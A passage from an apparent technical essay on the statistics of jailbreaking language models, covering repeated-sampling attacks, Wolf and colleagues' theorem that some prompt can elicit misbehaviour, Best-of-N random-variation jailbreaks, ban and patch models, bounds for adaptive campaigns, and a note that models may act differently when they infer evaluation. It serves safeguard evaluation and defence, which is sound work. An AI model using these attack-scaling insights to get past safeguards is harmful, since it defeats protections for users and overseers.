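A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formula, called a softmax, for turning each possible token's score z into a probability. The formula divides e^z by the sum of these terms for all tokens. Since e^z is always positive, every token has a probability above zero, and so does every finite sequence of tokens. If the model samples from these probabilities without restriction, any given answer to a prompt has a fixed probability above zero on every attempt, so an attacker who keeps resending the prompt will eventually get that answer.

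"Eventually" may be an extremely long time. If each token of a particular 100-token answer has a one in ten chance, that exact answer has a chance of 10^(−100). The chance of getting some harmful answer is larger, because the same content can be worded in many ways and the chances of each wording add up. But we can't tell from the softmax alone whether that total is 1% or far too small to matter.

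Common decoding settings also remove the guarantee. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, and nucleus sampling discards the least likely ones. If these settings exclude an answer for a given prompt, the attacker can't get that answer by resending the prompt.

A deterministic filter likewise gives the same verdict on the same string every time. If it blocks a prompt, the attacker gains nothing by sending that prompt again. If it checks only the model's answers, repetition can still help, because the model may word its next answer differently. Suppose 1% of answers are harmful and the filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000. The chance of a bypass is then 0.001% per attempt, and the attacker has a 50% chance of at least one bypass after about 69,300 attempts. If the filter misses no harmful wording, or the attacker's attempts can never produce the wordings it misses, the chance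 stays at zero however many attempts he makes.

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) prove an upper limit, valid for every possible prompt, on the chance that a system gives a particular forbidden answer. They pair a large model with a small guide model trained only on permitted topics. The large model proposes an answer, and the system accepts it only if the large model's probability for it exceeds the guide's by no more than a set factor per token. After a set number of rejections, the system declines to answer. The guide scores the answer without seeing the prompt, so nothing the attacker writes can raise the limit.

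Emde and colleagues estimate that the operator of a system that handles ten requests a second should aim to limit the chance of a forbidden answer to about 10^(−9) per attempt if it can tolerate one such failure a year. Under that limit, even a perfect adaptive attacker would have at most a 0.1% chance of success in a million attempts, and would need at least 693 million attempts for even odds. But the certificate limits the chance of each forbidden answer separately, so the chance of getting any one of a thousand forbidden answers could be a thousand times as high. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the limits for all forbidden answers is infeasible, so they test a finite sample instead.

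### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

An attacker who can change the prompt has more options than one who only repeats it. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can make a model misbehave even if it almost never does so unprompted.

They treat the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture,

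P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊,

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone enters a prompt. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. The theorem assumes three things about the ill-behaved component:

- Its weight α is above zero.
- Its average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
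- It remains distinguishable from the well-behaved component. On text that P₋ generates, the logarithm of the ratio between the two components' probabilities for the next sentence averages more than a positive number β, however long the text already is.

Then for any ε above zero there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences need be no more than

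(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

The proof works like Bayesian updating. A prompt shifts weight towards the component more likely to have produced it, and a suitable sentence multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by about e^β. Suppose log(1/α) is 20 and β is 10, both within the ranges Wolf and colleagues consider possible for the LLaMA family of models. The ill-behaved component starts with odds of about one to 485 million. After one such sentence its odds are one to 22,000, after two they are even, and after three they are 22,000 to one in its favour. The prompt length needed grows with log(1/α), so making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds less than one sentence in this example.

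Other protections lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but do not prevent the bypass. Fixed instructions placed before the user's text increase the required length in proportion to their own length. In a conversation, the attacker needs more text in total because the model's early refusals strengthen the well-behaved component. Generating n responses and showing only the best-behaved one adds (log n)/β sentences to the required length, or about 0.7 sentences for a thousand responses if β is 10.

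Wolf and colleagues also tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. They could not extract an ill-behaved component from the model, so they used a copy they had trained to misbehave. The chat model's behaviour approached the copy's within a few sentences when given prompts drawn from the copy, roughly as the theory predicted. This supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't show that the model is a mixture of the assumed kind.

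The theorem proves that a bypassing prompt exists, but it doesn't give a hazard, because it doesn't establish how likely an attacker is to send such a prompt. In terms of the earlier decomposition, it puts the worst-case rate f_max close to the failure rate of the ill-behaved component. If the attacker keeps at least some fixed chance of sending such a prompt on each attempt, the sum rule makes a bypass certain. That chance could be minute for someone typing at random, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^270 prompts of 60 tokens. But a further theorem in the paper shows that, with an extra assumption about variance, most sufficiently long prompts drawn from the ill-behaved component work. An attacker with a good substitute for that component may therefore need only a few attempts.

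### Replies and later proofs

The theorem assumes that α is above zero, so it does not apply to a training method that removes a behaviour completely. Wolf and colleagues accept this, and also suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory serve as a safeguard. Their theorem covers a model whose weights and internal workings stay fixed after training, but not a separate filter that blocks the model's answers.

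Wolf and colleagues, part of the same group, gave a more direct reply in a 2024 paper on steering, in which the operator adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it is answering. They assume that good and bad answers are linearly separable in the model's final layer and that the steering vector separates them. Under these assumptions, strong enough steering can produce an aligned response to any attack. But as steering gets stronger, the model's helpfulness, measured as its chance of answering ordinary questions correctly, falls slowly at first and eventually towards zero.

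This guarantee still allows an attacker to succeed through repetition. In the formula, steering divides the odds of a bad answer by at least e^(2x), where x is proportional to the steering strength. If an attack works 99% of the time on the unsteered model, an x of 5 reduces its chance to at most 0.45%. At that limit, an attacker who repeated the attack would have even odds of succeeding at least once after about 155 attempts. Stronger steering would increase the number of attempts needed, but no finite strength reduces the limit to zero.

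Two later papers reach pessimistic conclusions with different arguments. *Mission Impossible* (2024) proves that ways to jailbreak a model remain after alignment, assuming that the model continues to give meaningful answers, so the proof does not cover a model that gives the same reply to every request. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that no single setting of a model's parameters can exactly meet two different requirements, one for harmful inputs and one for benign inputs. The proof treats the model as an analytic function, which is a very smooth kind. If two such functions agree on any small open region, they agree everywhere on the connected region around it. A model that exactly met the requirement for harmful inputs would therefore have to follow it on benign inputs too.

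That proof shows only that no model can meet both requirements exactly, not how closely one could approximate them. A model that narrowly missed them might have a hazard too small for any attacker to exploit. A developer can't use either paper's existence result to predict how many attempts a bypass will take.

### Budgets, bans and patches

Every attacker eventually stops, so the chance of success depends on the hazards up to that point. With a fixed p of one in a million, a bypass is certain in the limit, but an attacker who stops after 10,000 attempts has only about a 1% chance. The developer also has to consider the attempts of all attackers combined. If a million people each make 100 attempts at the same p, each has only a 0.01% chance, but the developer should expect about 100 bypasses.

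A ban ends one account's sequence of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the developer bans the account after a failed attempt with probability b, the chance of a bypass before the ban is

p / (p + (1 − p) × b).

For p = 0.1% and b = 1%, this is 9.1%, and raising b to 10% lowers it to 1.0%. But if the attacker can open ten accounts one after another, his chance with b = 1% is about 61%. If he can always open another, a bypass is certain again, because each new account gives him the same chance. Bans therefore work mainly by making further attempts harder, and how much they help depends on how hard it is to get a new account.

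Patches change the hazard. If each patch only undoes what the attacker has learned and resets the hazard to 0.1%, the hazards still add up to infinity. Patches that permanently lower the hazard can keep the total finite. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% and each patch permanently halves it. With a patch after every 1,000 attempts, the hazards add up to about 2, and the chance of a bypass levels off at about 86%. If equally effective patches come ten times as often, after every 100 attempts, the hazards add up to about 0.2 and the chance levels off at about 18%.

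Valizadeh and van Dijk's *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (2019) analyses a similar contest in computer networks. The attacker needs k successful moves to reach his goal, such as infecting k machines, and the defender learns from each move she observes. After l observed moves, she detects and stops the next one with probability f(l). If her miss rate, 1 − f(l), falls at least as fast as 1/l², the attacker's chance of reaching the goal within a given time is negligible for large k. His expected number of successful moves grows only logarithmically with his time budget. If f(l) does not approach 1, the time he needs to reach the goal grows only polynomially with k.

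The inverse square also appears in the 0.1/t² case, where the total hazard is finite. Valizadeh and van Dijk conclude that the defender must learn fast enough about every possible method of attack, because the attacker needs only one that she learns too slowly. Their guarantee also depends on the attacker needing many successful moves. But a chatbot that gives away a recipe has failed after one successful move, and the defender has observed nothing before the first attempt.

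## Theory: what a run of failed attacks proves when attempts build on each other

The zero-failure bound on an attack's chance of success is about 0.3% per attempt after 1,000 failed attempts. It assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. An adaptive attacker breaks both assumptions, but 1,000 failures in a row still support a bound of about the same size on the average chance of success across those attempts. They don't limit the chance that the next attempt succeeds.

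### A bound on the attempts already made

Let p(t) be the chance that attempt t succeeds given the history, including every earlier prompt and reply. The hazard h(t) is the chance that attempt t succeeds given only that all earlier attempts failed. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 10% chance of success. If it fails, there is a 50% chance that the refusal contains a clue. The second attempt has a 50% chance of success with a clue and no chance without one. The hazard at the second attempt is therefore 25%, but p(2) is either 50% or zero, depending on the refusal.

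However the attacker learns, the probability that no attempt succeeds while the p(t) add up to at least c is at most e^(−c). To prove this, imagine a bettor who starts with $1 and stakes all his money on the failure of each attempt, at fair odds. A failure multiplies his money by 1/(1 − p(t)), and a bypass wipes him out for good. If the first n attempts all fail, he has

M(n) = 1 / [(1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(n))]

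dollars, and after the first bypass M(n) is 0. The proof has three steps:

1. His average wealth never exceeds $1. If he has M(n) dollars, the next attempt leaves him with M(n)/(1 − p(n+1)) with probability 1 − p(n+1) and with nothing otherwise, which averages out to M(n). Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. (If an attempt is certain to succeed, he simply loses everything, which can only lower the average.)
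2. If all attempts fail and their chances add up to at least c, he has at least e^c dollars. This is because 1 − p ≤ e^(−p), so each failure multiplies his money by at least e^p(t).
3. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 reaches e^c with probability at most e^(−c).

In the example with the clue, there is a 22.5% chance that the attacker gets the clue and fails twice, which leaves the bettor with $2.22. There is a 45% chance that the attacker gets no clue and fails twice, which leaves the bettor with $1.11. Otherwise the bettor has nothing. His average is still $1 because the odds on the bet change when the clue improves the attacker's chances.

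With c = 3, the limit e^(−3) is just under 5%. So if all n attempts fail, the average of p(1), …, p(n) is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 0.3% for 1,000 attempts. If an attacker's chance of success is 0.1% on each of the first 500 attempts and 0.5% on each of the next 500, the probabilities add up to 3 and he has a 4.9% chance of failing every time. With a constant 0.3% chance of success, he would have a 5.0% chance of failing every time.

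As with the ordinary bound, the 95% applies to the method over many campaigns. At most 5% of all campaigns will have chances that add up to 3 or more and still end without a bypass. The bound can still be wrong for more than 5% of the clean campaigns. If every campaign's chances added up to 5, fewer than 1% of campaigns would end clean, but the bound would be wrong for every one that did.

Freedman (1973), in *Another Note on the Borel-Cantelli Lemma and the Strong Law*, proved more generally that the number of dependent events that occur tends to be close to the sum of their conditional probabilities, and that large gaps in either direction are exponentially unlikely. Freedman also showed that if each conditional probability is small and their sum is nearly constant at a, the number of events roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean a. The chance of no events is then about e^(−a),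 so the bound can't be improved much without further assumptions.

### What the history may include

The bound can become uninformative if the history includes too much, such as the prompt the attacker has already picked. Suppose an attacker's program faces a deterministic filter and picks its next prompt at random from a set of candidates, one in 500 of which would get through. The chance of success is 0.2% just before the program picks and either 0 or 100% afterward, depending on the prompt.

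The proof works in both cases. But if p(t) takes the chosen string into account, every failed attempt has p(t) = 0, and the bound shows only that the average of 1,000 zeros is below 0.3%. The bound is informative only if p(t) is calculated before the attacker chooses his input. Then p(t) is again the sum of a(x) × f(x), where a(x) is the probability that he sends input x next, given what he has learned.

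For an automated attacker that makes random choices, a(x) is well defined, and a researcher could estimate it by rerunning the program from the same point. Nobody can rerun a human attacker, so her p(t) can only be someone's degree of belief about what she might type. A fixed list of prompts has a similar problem when the filter is deterministic, because the list determines every outcome before the first attempt. The bound then requires some randomness in how the list was chosen.

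### Confidence sequences

The bound also holds whenever a tester chooses to stop. Suppose the bettor quits as soon as the chances add up to c. His average wealth is still at most $1, so the probability that the total ever reaches c without a bypass is at most e^(−c). The tester can therefore check her record after every attempt and quote 3/n at any point before the first bypass.

Once there has been a bypass, she needs a more general tool, such as a confidence sequence. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. Someone who recalculates it after every observation and stops when she likes the result will be wrong more than 5% of the time. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after each observation, with a 95% probability that *every* interval contains its target value. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that the two definitions differ in whether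 "for every sample size" is inside or outside the probability statement.

In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) construct such intervals for the average conditional expectation of the observations so far, which for attacks is the average of p(1), …, p(n). The observations need not be independent or share a mean, so the average can change as the attacker learns. The intervals can be less than twice as wide as ordinary ones.

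Confidence sequences can still be too wide for rare bypasses. The simplest formula in the paper, scaled to outcomes of 0 or 1, gives a margin of about 6.5 percentage points after 1,000 attempts, which is of little use if the rate is below 1%. Howard and colleagues also derive intervals that suit rare events better because they narrow when outcomes vary little. Researchers have begun to use the method on AI models, for example in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which also reviews its use when earlier results determine what to sample next. But even an ideal confidence sequence estimates only the average bypass rate over past attempts.

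### The next attempt

Suppose an attacker spends 1,000 attempts learning how a safeguard works. None of them can succeed, but he learns enough from them that attempt 1,001 is certain to. After the 1,000 failures, the bound on his average chance of success over those attempts is 0.3%. This is correct, since the average is zero, but it doesn't limit the chance that the next attempt succeeds, which is 100%.

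Failed attempts can plausibly help an attacker. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, treat each reply from a model as a leak of information and find that adaptive attackers need fewer queries when each reply leaks more.

The table compares this attacker with three others, all of whom have an average chance of 0.01% over their first 1,000 attempts.

| Attacker | Chance that the first 1,000 attempts all fail | Chance on attempt 1,001 | Chance of a bypass in attempts 1,001 to 2,000 |
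|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ideas with a 1% chance each, then none | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Constant chance of 0.01% | 90% | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| Chance grows in proportion to the number of attempts | 90% | 0.02% | 26% |
| 1,000 attempts of pure learning, then certain success | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All four are likely to produce a clean record, so the record barely helps to tell them apart. If anything, it is slight evidence that the attacker is the one about to succeed.

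To forecast the next attempt, an evaluator has to assume something about how fast the attacker can improve. If she assumes that his chance of success on the next attempt is at most k times his average chance so far, the 95% upper bound on it after n failures is 3k/n. With k = 10 and 1,000 failures, that is 3%. But she can't determine the right value of k from a run of failures, and for the attacker who only learns, no finite k is large enough. She would need evidence from other campaigns in which attackers eventually succeeded, or from the attacker's partial progress in this one.

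### Adaptive bias in software testing

Software engineers have faced the same problem with fuzzers, programs that generate many test inputs to find bugs in other programs. A fuzzer can run indefinitely, so engineers have to decide when to stop it. If it has found no bug so far, they want to know the residual risk, the chance that the next input would reveal one.

The simplest kind, a blackbox fuzzer, generates inputs without looking at what happens inside the program. For this kind, engineers can borrow methods from ecology for estimating the chance that the next animal caught belongs to a species not yet seen. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* uses one of these, the Good–Turing estimator. In its simplest form, the estimator divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of observations. If a fuzzer has run 100,000 inputs and 20 parts of the program have each been reached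 by only one input, the estimated chance that the next input reaches a new part is 0.02%.

Greybox fuzzers, which are now widespread, track which parts of the program each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach something new, and alter those to make more. This changes the distribution of inputs during the test, much as an adaptive attacker changes his prompts after reading a refusal. *STADS* (2018), which introduced the comparison with species discovery, reported in a preliminary study that the estimators performed well even for AFL, a leading greybox fuzzer.

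*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk in a greybox campaign. An engineer who stops when the estimate falls below her limit may need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to get the actual risk that low. The paper calls the cause adaptive bias, meaning that the probability of discovering a specific error increases over the campaign.

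A fuzzer's chance of finding a particular bug can also increase while it reaches new code more slowly. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues note in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* that the rate at which a fuzzer reaches new code keeps dropping as it spends more resources. An engineer who looks only at this rate would conclude that the fuzzer is running out of things to find, even though it may be getting closer to a serious error.

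Böhme and colleagues argue that residual risk can't be estimated directly for a greybox fuzzing campaign. They propose using the chance that the next input reaches new code as an upper bound on that risk, and developed two classes of estimators that allow for adaptive bias. This works because a fuzzer makes visible progress before it finds a bug. A chatbot's evaluators might look for similar signs, such as answers that are partly helpful or prompts that a filter only narrowly blocks. But they would need reason to believe that such signs appear before a bypass, and an attacker who practises on another model may show none.

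Even in fuzzing, the correction is unfinished. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) examine a recent hypothesis about a related estimate, the total code a fuzzer can reach. The hypothesis is that adaptive bias is smallest when the number of items seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. They note that a lack of ground truth has made this hard to test. Evaluators of AI safeguards have the same difficulty, since they rarely know how many ways past a safeguard remain undiscovered.

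### One campaign is one draw

A developer usually cares more about whether the next attacker will get through than about one attacker's next attempt. Suppose 30% of expert teams would think of an approach that always works against a safeguard, and the other 70% never would. The developer hires one team, whose 10,000 attempts all fail. The bound puts that team's average chance per attempt below 0.03%, but the next team still has a 30% chance of a bypass. More attempts by the first team would lower the bound further but give the developer no information about the second team.

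This is why Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as a single trial, however many attempts it includes. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. Kaur thinks counting each attempt as a trial is the most likely way for evaluators to misapply the statistics in their own favour.

The zero-failure bound can then be applied to campaigns instead of attempts. After one campaign without a successful attack, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is 95%, which is practically no information. Ten such campaigns lower the bound to 26%, and 59 lower it to 5%. The bound is valid only if the campaigns are independent and comparable, with attackers from the same pool, similar budgets and an unchanged safeguard. It therefore doesn't apply if the developer patches the safeguard after each campaign or if teams share their notes.

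Reliability engineers have worked out how much dependence can weaken a clean record. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider software that must respond correctly to occasional demands, such as the protection system of a nuclear power plant. In their model the long-run failure rate is x, and a failure is followed by another failure with probability λ. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is

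(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n − 1).

If λ = x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ = 1, every test repeats the first result and the formula gives 1 − x, so n clean tests provide no more evidence than one. Between these extremes, dependence can still greatly change the chance of a clean run. With a long-run failure rate of 1%, the chance that 1,000 independent tests are all clean is 0.004%. If failures come in bursts, with λ = 0.9, the chance is 36%.

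This doesn't contradict the martingale bound. With λ = 0.9, the chance of failure after a successful test is only about 0.1%, so a clean run of 1,000 tests had a low average risk and happened to miss the bursts. Salako and Zhao suggest that assessors state how confident they are in independence and then calculate the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with that level of confidence. They warn that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

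### When a clean campaign is strong evidence

Few developers have the resources to run 59 expert campaigns, but a single failed campaign can still be informative if it would probably have succeeded against a weak safeguard. Kaur measures how informative it is by comparing how likely the campaign would be to fail if the risk were elevated with how likely it would be to fail if the risk were acceptable.

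An ordinary benchmark might test whether 1% of prompts draw a harmful answer or only 0.5% do. If 520 prompts draw none, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. A clean result is therefore strong evidence only when harmful answers would have been common. Even 100,000 independent prompts with no harmful answers would shift the odds less than twofold if the higher rate were below about 0.0014% and the lower rate were half that.

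Kaur extends the calculation to adaptive campaigns by replacing the two harm rates with the probabilities that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system (q1) and against an acceptable one (q0). Each failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − q1)/(1 − q0). The table applies this formula to Kaur's example rates, which are illustrative rather than measured, and assumes even initial odds that the system is unsafe.

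| q1 (unsafe system) | q0 (acceptable system) | Chance of being unsafe after one clean campaign | After five clean campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 85% | 40% | 12% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

An attack that nearly always works is therefore not necessarily a good test. If it succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems, its failure is no evidence about which kind it faced. A failed campaign is strong evidence of safety when such campaigns succeed much more often against unsafe systems than safe ones. Suppose a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe systems and 10% of the time against safe ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds toward safety as much as about 4,400 benchmark prompts with no harmful responses, if unsafe systems respond harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and safe ones to 0.05%.

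The hard part is estimating q1 and q0. For q1, Kaur recommends a positive control, in which evaluators measure how often their procedure succeeds on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this rate. The equivalent for a safeguard would be a version with a known weakness, given to attackers who don't know what the weakness is. If nine teams in ten find it, their failure to break the real safeguard is some evidence that it is secure, but if none do, that failure is very little evidence.

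A positive control can still make a campaign look more informative than it is. The planted weakness may be easier to find than the real ones, and Kaur points out that a model may behave differently when it infers that someone is evaluating it. The other rate, q0, is even harder to measure, because evaluators would need a system they already know is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit on q0 when no estimate is available, which gives a cautious value for the evidence.

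Kaur's limits for rare harms also assume a limited number of roughly independent trials. Under that assumption, a failure ten times as rare takes about ten times as many trials to find, but an adaptive attacker might need far fewer. According to Kaur, the most important open question for these results is how adaptive searches scale when failures are rare. Evaluators can only answer it by measuring how success changes as attackers learn.

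## Experiments with attackers that repeat without learning

The simplest attacker to measure is one that doesn't learn. A program sends random variations of a request that the model refuses, without using earlier results to choose the next one. Each attempt is drawn independently from the same attack distribution, so the chance of success should stay the same if the model and its settings do. Experiments with such programs come closest to a series of Bernoulli trials.

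### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, used a program to send a model up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. For each request, the program stopped at the first answer that an automated judge flagged as harmful, and the researchers then read every flagged answer. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 89% of the requests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78%. When sent each request only once, in its original wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the percentages matter less now than how success grew with the number of attempts.

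Most of the successes came early. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the program succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts each and on 78% within 10,000. If a single p applied to every request, the 41% figure would imply a p of about 0.53%, and the program would have succeeded on 99.5% of requests within 1,000 attempts.

The random variation matters as well as the repetition. Hughes and colleagues also sent the original wording 500 times. On three leading models, 500 varied attempts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as 500 unvaried ones. They then repeated the tests at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and at 0 a model gives nearly the same answer every time. At this setting, repeating the original wording gained very little, but varied requests still worked, with success rates 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1.

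The researchers also took prompts that had worked once and resent each one 100 times. At temperature 1, the same prompt worked again 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some variations are therefore much better than others, but few work every time. Suppose 1% of variations work half the time and the rest never work. A fresh variation then has a 0.5% chance of success, while one that has already worked has a 50% chance of working again. After a first success, an attacker who reused that variation would succeed a hundred times as often as one who discarded it, but he would be using feedback. An attacker who always draws a fresh variation has the same 0.5% chance on every attempt, however much the variations differ.

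### Differences between requests

Differences between requests do matter, because the program draws a new variation for each attempt but keeps the same request. Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate at N attempts (ASR) roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b).

When the success rate is high, the left side is close to the share of requests without a bypass. If p were fixed, this share would shrink exponentially, which is much faster in the long run.

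Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used the same data to explain the difference. They found that the chance of continued failure on each request falls exponentially, as it would if p were fixed. The power law appears only in the average over requests, because a few requests have an extremely small p and remain without a bypass long after the others. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1), the average follows a power law with exponent b. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds.

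This also explains why Llama 3 8B didn't fit the pattern. The success rate on that model rose faster than any power law, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the program succeeded on every request within its budget. There was no group of very hard requests to slow the average down.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose p varies between requests according to a Beta(0.5, 49.5) distribution. Its mean is 1%, but half the requests have a p below 0.46% and a quarter below 0.1%. The chance that a randomly chosen request withstands n attempts is the average of (1 − p)^n, which is very nearly √(49.25 / (n + 49.25)).

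| Attempts per request | Success if p is 1% for every request | Success if p varies (mean 1%) | Chance that the next attempt succeeds after this many failures, if p varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 0.83% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 78% | 0.048% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 93% | 0.005% |

The two cases are hard to tell apart after ten attempts but differ greatly by 1,000. To succeed on 95% of requests, an attacker needs 299 attempts per request if p is the same for every request and about 19,650 if p varies between requests.

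The last column gives the hazard for a request picked at random. After n failures, that request's p has a Beta(0.5, 49.5 + n) distribution, so the hazard is the mean, 0.5/(50 + n). The hazard falls by a factor of about 200 over 10,000 attempts. As in the earlier beta example, it falls only because the easier requests drop out first.

This makes it risky to convert a published success rate into a per-attempt probability. In the example, the usual conversion gives 0.55% from the result at 100 attempts, 0.15% at 1,000, and 0.027% at 10,000. Two evaluators who tested the same model in the same way could therefore report per-attempt probabilities that differ by a factor of 20, only because one made more attempts.

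The exponential pattern for single requests is weak evidence that p stays fixed, because the experimental design almost guarantees that pattern. Researchers also usually calculate the curves without regard to the order of attempts. Hughes and colleagues, for example, shuffled the recorded outcomes for each request and averaged over many shuffles, so a run in which p drifted upward could produce the same curve as one in which it drifted downward. A better check is to run the whole experiment twice and compare the results for each request. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, did this on two small models, and the logarithms of the measured probabilities correlated at 0.85 for one and 0.96 for the other. This suggests that each request had a reasonably stable p, at least on models that did not change between runs.

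### The shape of the curve

Evaluators care about the shape of the curve because they want to predict the results of long attacks from short ones. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. Their predictions were too low for the models with the highest final attack success rates. In 2026, three groups proposed different accounts of the curve.

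In January, Feng and colleagues assumed that p follows a beta distribution across requests, as in the example above. They tested three attack programs on two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, with two judges. Their method does better than the obvious one, which takes each request's observed success rate as its p. The obvious method sets p to zero for any request with no bypass in the first 100 attempts, so it predicts no bypass in later attempts either. For the random variation attack on GPT-4.1 mini, the actual success rate at 1,000 attempts was 92.6% according to one judge. The obvious method predicted 77.2%, and the beta method predicted 89.4%.

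The beta method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. From 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that one attack on Llama 3.1 8B would need 466 attempts to succeed on 95% of requests, and it needed 484. For another attack on the same model, they predicted 382 attempts, and it needed 320. These predictions are useful, but they extrapolate to at most two or three times the number of attempts observed.

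In March, Halder and colleagues reported that the power law can turn into an exponential. They sampled many answers to plain requests and to requests with an added adversarial text. Attack programs had searched for effective wordings when writing these texts, but the texts stayed fixed during sampling, so the attacker wasn't learning at that stage. On several open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, success on plain requests grew roughly as a power law. With a strong adversarial text, the share of requests without a bypass fell exponentially. For a stronger OpenAI model, the power law persisted even under attack.

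Halder and colleagues attribute this to a strong attack giving even the safest request some minimum chance of a bypass. On Llama 3.2 3B with an adversarial text, they put this minimum at about 10% per answer. If no request is safer than that, fewer than 1% of requests can remain without a bypass after 50 answers. They also derive the two regimes from a model in which text behaves like a physical system of interacting spins and the attack acts as a magnetic field. This spin model matches the experiments qualitatively. Numerical limits in the code make the curves for strong attacks unreliable once only about one request in a thousand remains without a bypass.

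In September, Biroli disputed both accounts. He sent 10,000 random variations of each of 400 harmful requests to two small Qwen models (3 billion and 7 billion parameters) and sampled one answer per variation. In a separate run, he used 100 variations and sampled 300 answers to each. Most of these variations changed the model's internal representation of the request, which requires access to the model itself. A smaller test with text variations like those of Hughes and colleagues showed the same general pattern with different numbers.

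Neither a constant exponent nor a beta distribution fits Biroli's data very well. On the larger model, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. A tenfold increase in attempts would cut the share of requests without a bypass by a factor of about 2 at an exponent of 0.33 and nearly 8 at 0.89. Biroli models the logarithm of p as roughly normally distributed across requests, which gives fewer extremely hard requests than a power law requires.

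Biroli attributes the exponential turn to the limited number of requests in a test set. Suppose a set has three requests, with bypass chances of 10%, 1% and 0.1% per attempt. After a few thousand attempts, only the hardest has any real chance of remaining without a bypass, and that chance falls exponentially with further attempts. Adding a fourth request with a chance of 0.01% would make the exponential stretch start about ten times later. Biroli saw the same effect in random subsets of his 400 requests. Each subset followed the general curve until its hardest request dominated the result, which took more attempts in larger subsets.

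Halder and colleagues' experiments don't rule this explanation out. A strong adversarial text raises the chance of a bypass for every request, including the hardest, so a short test could reach the exponential stretch even if there were no minimum chance for requests in general. But Biroli did not repeat their experiments, and he claims only that his explanation is consistent with the reported turn. Applying the same strong attack to larger and larger sets of requests would settle the matter. Biroli would be right if the turn kept moving to higher numbers of attempts, but if it stayed in place, there would be good reason to believe in a minimum.

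The dispute over forecasts is partly about how to measure error. Biroli fitted all the methods to data from up to 100 variations and predicted the share of requests that would still have no bypass at up to 10,000. His own method's predictions were off by an average factor of 1.04 to 1.23, depending on the model and the judge, compared with 1.25 to 1.94 for the beta method and 1.4 to 20 for a simple power law. But a factor of two in the share of failures can be a small error in the success rate. If 2% of requests still have no bypass and a method predicts 4%, it predicts a success rate of 96% instead of 98%. Feng and colleagues' small errors in percentage points are therefore compatible with Biroli's criticism.

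Biroli's advantage is limited in two further ways. On the smaller model and with his main judge, his method and the beta method were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Their accuracy differed only where fewer than one request in a thousand remained, which is less than half a request in a set of 400. He also fitted his model to 300 answers for each of 100 variations, or 30,000 answers per request, to predict 10,000. Feng and colleagues used 100 answers to predict 1,000. Biroli's results are good evidence against a constant exponent, but they don't show that his method would save an evaluator any work.

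### The effect of the judge

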